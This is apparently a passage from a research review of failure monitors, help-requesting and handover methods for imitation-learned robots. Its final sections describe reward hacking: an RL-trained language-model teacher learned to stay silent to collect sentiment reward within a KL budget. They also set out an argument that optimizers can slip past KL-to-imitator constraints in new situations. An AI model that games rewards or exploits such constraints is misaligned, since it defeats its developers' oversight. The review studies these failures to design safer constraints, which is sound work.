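| FIPER, time-varying, whole rollouts | 72% | 16% | 8% | 53% |
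| FIPER, separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 5% | 39% |

Test sets hide this effect because researchers include so many failures in them. FoMo-FD was tested on four failures for every success, so over 99% of the rollouts it flagged were failures. Improving the policy also makes each alarm less likely to be real, because fewer rollouts fail. For half the alarms in the worked example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.6%, and setting a threshold for that rate requires at least 61 successful calibration rollouts.

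How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive they are. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* contrasts surgery, where an early warning may justify extra false alarms, with a warehouse, where a misplaced box is rarely dangerous but a person has to check every alarm.

### A probe that ranked well and warned too often

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) describes a monitor that had an excellent ranking score but gave frequent warnings under normal conditions. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five LIBERO-10 tasks, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

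They recorded the activity of one internal layer at every step and trained a linear probe on it to recognize steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs with the rectangle, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They also tried action disagreement, which measures how much the action varies when the image shifts slightly. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

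Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores from runs with the normal image. Two consecutive scores above the threshold started a warning, which lasted three steps. In runs with the normal image, the probe gave 3.32 warnings per run, but warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps. These figures are consistent with runs of about 380 steps, since 3.32 warnings of three steps each take up about ten steps.

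The high AUROC doesn't contradict this, because it compares steps within failed runs and doesn't measure how often the probe warns in successful ones. A score that only tracked progress through the task might also get a high AUROC. Pre-failure steps were also rare. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about 35% of the steps the probe would flag were in the 15-step window.

Several limitations make both figures hard to generalize:

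- The runs for training and testing the probe shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may have recognized particular runs. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.
- Simple automatic rules determined when each failure began, and nobody checked them by hand.
- The warning count comes from the same runs that set the threshold, so it doesn't estimate the rate on new runs.
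- With the normal image, 43 of 100 runs in the main test failed, so some of the warnings may have been justified.

Setting the threshold by ranking the highest scores of separate successful runs would have raised it and limited the false alarms. Mahato and Ren did not measure how many failures the probe would still have caught.

### What to ask of a monitor

An AUROC doesn't tell an operator what will happen at the threshold in use. These measures are more informative:

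- **False alarms per successful rollout.** The rollouts should be new ones, and their number matters. No false alarms in 20 successes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.
- **Failures caught at that same threshold.** Naturally occurring failures should have their own figure, since induced ones may be easier to detect.
- **Time left to act.** FoMo-FD's alarms came 0.98 seconds after the failure began on average, and 3.4 seconds after for needles that started in unusual positions. Römer and colleagues warn that average detection time can mislead, because a monitor that flags every rollout immediately has a perfect one.
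- **Both error rates after a change in conditions.** The designer should set the threshold before the change and leave it alone.
- **The share of alarms that are real.** This should use the failure rate expected in operation, not the one in the test set.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines accuracy and speed in one number, the average of two scores. The first is the share of successes left unflagged. In the second, a failure caught at time $t$ of a maximum $T$ counts as $1-t/T$ and a missed one as 0. A monitor that flags everything at the first step scores 0.5, and so does one that flags every failure and no successes, but only at the last step. FIPER's best score was 0.65.

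## Stopping, asking for help and handing over control

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something sensible to do next, and a cloned policy's training data rarely includes examples of stopping or asking for help. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) similarly argue in *InFeR* that a policy can't learn recovery from data that contains no failures or recoveries. A designer has to add these responses separately.

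Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot arm that cuts its motors may drop the glass it is holding, and a car that brakes hard in a fast lane may cause a crash. A person who takes over needs a moment to understand the situation. The right fallback therefore depends on the task, and the alarm has to come early enough for that fallback to work.

### Letting the learner call the expert

Several variants of DAgger reduce the expert's work by letting the learner decide when to ask for help. A deployed robot can use the same rule to decide when to hand over control.

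*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger with a second network. This network predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only these moments go into the new training data.

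In a racing simulator, a policy trained by plain behavioral cloning drove poorly alone but perfectly with this safety network. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% of the time in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the policy also drove perfectly by itself. The expert was a program that knew the position of every car and could take over instantly, so these figures don't measure human effort. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety network to predict the difference one second ahead, which would give a human some warning, and saw a similar trend.

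A fixed threshold treats a steering error on an open road like the same error beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore add a second condition. They train several networks and let the learner act only if

$$\|\bar a - a_{\text{exp}}\|^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

Here $\bar a$ is the networks' average action, $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's action, $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the networks, and $\tau$ and $\chi$ are thresholds. Suppose the expert steers 10 degrees, and three networks propose 0, 10 and 20. Their average matches the expert's action, but only by chance. The variance is 67, so the second condition gives control to the expert. If the networks propose 9, 10 and 11, the variance is 0.67 and the learner can drive.

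Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum. The variance condition let the learner act mostly near states in its training data, while the comparison with the expert also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where learner and expert happened to agree. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, using the variance condition alone produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

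The method assumes that unfamiliar states are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails where the expert often has to pass close to danger. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the expert also supplies an action at every step. This lets control switch without waiting for the expert to react, but the expert has no chance to rest.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) deals with both problems. The robot calls a person if its state is novel, again measured by disagreement within an ensemble, or risky. Risk is one minus the policy's estimated chance of reaching its goal, with later success counting for less. A robot bringing a spoon to someone's mouth may be in a familiar state and still need help, because small errors matter there.

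The supervisor sets a budget instead of thresholds. With a budget of 1% of time steps, the robot asks when its novelty or risk exceeds the 99th percentile of the states it has visited so far. If the two never exceed their thresholds together, the robot would ask on about 2% of those steps. The person hands control back only when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and the risk is below its median. This makes interventions longer but less frequent, which helps because switching has a cost of its own. Hoque and colleagues define the total burden as

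$$B = C\,(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ the time lost in switching and $I$ the length of each intervention. If switching costs 20 steps, ten interventions of 5 steps add up to a burden of 250. Two interventions of 25 steps involve the same amount of steering but a burden of only 90.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next-best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the participants' performance on the concentration task by 58%. Participants also intervened less and reported less frustration. With a person on call, the trained policies succeeded in every test, in simulation and on a real robot that routed a cable.

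### Asking which plan the user meant

A robot may also need help because its instructions are unclear. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan the robot's next step:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
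2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The system discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.9, the robot would go ahead.

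Conformal prediction sets the threshold, here using 400 example scenarios with known correct answers. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$, and the robot completes at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of new tasks. This holds with 99% probability over the choice of example scenarios. For multi-step tasks, the calibration uses the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step.

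The guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but the robot then asks for help more often. It requires that new tasks resemble the example scenarios and that people answer correctly. It also covers only the choice of plan, so a robot that correctly chooses the plastic bowl may still reach for the place where the bowl stood in training.

In simulated and real tasks, KnowNo, which has a robot ask for help when it is uncertain, reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. Much of the uncertainty in these tasks is about what the user wants, and more demonstrations wouldn't remove it. Asking is still worthwhile when, for example, a robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave and finds a plastic one and a metal one, because the metal one could start a fire.

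### Refusing a task before it starts

In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) use a router before a VLA's first movement. The router measures how far the features of the first image and the instruction lie from those of earlier successful attempts, and a small network then selects whether to act, think or abstain. If it selects thinking, the VLA's vision-language model describes the scene and the steps required, and the system adds this text to the instruction. The router then scores the task again, with acting and abstaining as the only options.

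The router was tested with SmolVLA and π0 in 1,440 simulated episodes. It abstained in 682 of them, and the policy would have failed in 641 of those, or 94%. Without the router, the two policies failed in about 56% of all episodes, so the abstentions were far from random. The added reasoning also raised the number of successes by 23 for SmolVLA and 48 for π0.

The table gives the results for SmolVLA on a real arm, with 30 attempts in each group.

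| Tasks | Success without router | Success with router | Abstentions | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.0% | 96.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar, with new distracting objects | 36.7% | 50.0% | 15 | 11 |
| New objects or ambiguous instructions | 6.7% | 13.3% | 25 | 23 |

The router separated the familiar tasks from the others well, but it was less successful at predicting failures within a group. On the hardest tasks, the policy failed 93% of the time without the router, so refusing 25 attempts at random would have prevented about 23 failures. With new distracting objects, refusing 15 attempts at random would have prevented about 9 or 10 failures, while the router prevented 11.

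The router needs failed rollouts to train on. It also decides only once, so it can't respond if a person moves the bottle halfway through the task. Izzo and colleagues suggest repeating the decision during the rollout.

### Backing away and steering back

InFeR, a system by Wang, Loo and Hsu, helps a mobile robot recover from an unfamiliar situation by finding which part of the camera image is responsible. They retrain the navigation policy with a penalty that keeps its image features close to a standard bell curve, so features far from that curve indicate an unfamiliar image. Grad-CAM, a standard method, then traces that distance back to regions of the image.

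If the unfamiliar region is on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise, it reverses its recent movements. After a set number of unsuccessful attempts, it stops and asks for help. The method needs no recordings of failures.

Wang and colleagues ran ten trials for each kind of failure on a four-legged robot. When an obstacle suddenly appeared nearby, the robot detected it in nine trials and recovered in eight. A version that chose its recovery movements at random recovered in five of nine. At dead ends, where the robot was supposed to call for help, the full system did so every time, after an average of 8.5 seconds. The random version did so in seven trials and took 17.4 seconds. Both versions correctly asked for help every time the cameras were blacked out. The full system also completed a 300-meter route through a building and a park without human intervention.

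There were few trials, and the system sometimes highlighted the wrong region and steered the robot back into the spot where it was stuck. Retracing also works only if the last few movements can be reversed, which is usually true when a mobile robot backs out of a corner but not when an arm has spilled something.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) corrects the policy's action before the robot carries it out. Its monitor gives each moment a safety score based on whether the object is in view, whether it looks familiar, and whether the gripper can grasp it well. A second network, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the lowest safety score that will occur if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For example, if the coming scores are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the lowest score indicates a problem that the positive average would hide.

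When $Q$ is negative, the monitor repeatedly changes the action a little in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a)}{\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)\|}$$

It stops when $Q$ is no longer negative, or after ten steps of size $\eta = 0.05$. To train the networks without damaging the robot, Ahmed and Begum built a photorealistic simulation from 100 photographs and collected about 500 rollouts per task in it, roughly 40% of which failed.

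The two tasks were to pick up a particular candy and to put an object in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs without the monitor, and in all 400 simulated runs and all 100 real ones with it. The real baseline figures are probably rounded or based on a different number of runs, since 25% of 50 isn't a whole number, but the improvement is too large for that to matter.

The tests moved objects by at most 5 centimeters and turned them by at most 30 degrees, the same ranges as in training. $Q$ became unreliable beyond these ranges. The simulation also made grasps that failed in reality look somewhat better than they were. Ahmed and Begum describe success from the safe region as guaranteed in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they claim only an empirical assurance.

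Their comparisons show that detecting danger is not enough for recovery. A classifier trained to recognize unsafe states had an AUROC of 0.987, but following its gradient led back to safety only 6.9% of the time, because the gradient was almost flat in unsafe regions. Disagreement among five copies of the policy had an AUROC of only 0.525. When the policy failed, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action, so a rule that calls for help only when an ensemble disagrees would have missed most of these failures.

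### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

These systems rely on learned scores that may fail in a new situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove what an ideal imitator could achieve by asking for help. Their imitator learns while it acts in a world that never resets, whereas most theory assumes repeated episodes that let the learner start afresh after a failure.

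The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. Whenever it sees the demonstrator act, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by weight and takes seriously every model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action $a$, it uses the *lowest* probability that any of these models assigns, and it asks the demonstrator with whatever probability remains:

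$$p(a)=\min_{m\,\in\,\text{top models}} m(a), \qquad p(\text{ask})=1-\sum_a p(a)$$

Suppose three models have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the imitator takes all three seriously.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ask | – | – | – | 0 | 0.8 |

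An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average and goes left 80% of the time. The cautious imitator goes left 10% of the time, goes right 10% of the time and asks for help the other 80%. If all three models gave each turn a probability of 0.5, the cautious imitator would never ask, so real variety in the demonstrator's behavior doesn't trigger questions.

Asking becomes rare over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of actions and $w$ the prior weight of the true model, then

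$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to approach zero, but the imitator may still keep asking forever. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Under a second theorem, the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues use this to bound the chance of any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control, such as a crash. The bound falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. It also assumes that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose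 an action.

The theorems assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The designer must also set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The bound on asking is extremely loose. With two actions, a thousand equally weighted models and $\alpha = w/100$, it is about $5\times10^{19}$, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any robot will run and still satisfy the bound.

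The imitator did far better in a small simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of their requests.

Such a calculation is feasible only for a small, neatly structured list of models. If the list contains every program that runs in linear time, the imitator is computable in principle but takes far too much computation to run.

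### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning and penalize it for moving too far from the original model, which imitates human text. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the original. They hope the model can then pursue reward without doing anything a person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this approach can fail in new situations, even if the original model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

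Suppose a company trains a taxi program by reinforcement learning to cover as much distance as possible, while keeping it close to an imitator of careful human drivers. It has never snowed in the recordings. The argument then goes as follows:

1. One model of the drivers, A, drives carefully in all weather. Another, B, drives carefully until it first snows and then goes as fast as possible. Both fit the recordings equally well.
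2. A Bayesian imitator that favors short programs can't dismiss B. If the instruction to switch takes 20 extra bits to write, B's weight is still at least $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of A's.
3. When it snows, the optimizer starts to behave like B. Its first moves are unlikely according to the imitator, so they incur a penalty.
4. The imitator then sees these moves in its history and shifts its belief toward B. It now expects speeding, so further speeding costs almost nothing.

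The penalty for the rest of the taxi's life is at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The general theorem extends the example from snow to any new event that is simple to describe, and from speeding to nearly optimal pursuit of any reward that is simple to describe. More recordings help only because the simple events they contain are no longer new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

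The direction of the divergence also matters, because training ensures that an imitator allows for what the demonstrator does, but not that it rules out what the demonstrator never does. Suppose the imitator takes some action 1% of the time and the demonstrator never takes it. An optimizer whose policy matches the imitator's has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

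Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by using the language model Mixtral to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning to elicit replies with positive sentiment, and limited its total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. If the teacher always adopts a behavior that the original produces in one conversation in 22,000, it diverges by about 10 nats.

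The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence was a simple pattern for Mixtral to continue. The first few empty messages used much of the teacher's budget, but later ones used little. The teacher could stay silent reliably with 20 nats and with moderate success with 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the original model above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower.

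The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can use some of its budget once to enter a simple pattern and then stay there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the best ways to earn reward are simple. The theorem is about an idealized learner that no computer can run exactly, and it proves that a harmful policy fits within the budget, but not that training would find it. A tight enough budget can still prevent the switch to a simple pattern, though it also limits what the optimizer can usefully learn.

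One proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true model is among its top models, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An optimizer that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator. If careful drivers never speed in snow, the cautious imitator gives speeding in snow a probability of zero, and no finite divergence budget allows it. Sometimes no action fits the budget, and the optimizer then has to ask for help.

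Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble might stand in for the top models, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. In the candy task, Ahmed and Begum's five policies tended to fail together. If all five assign high probability to the same wrong action, even the lowest of those probabilities is high, so the robot acts without asking for help.
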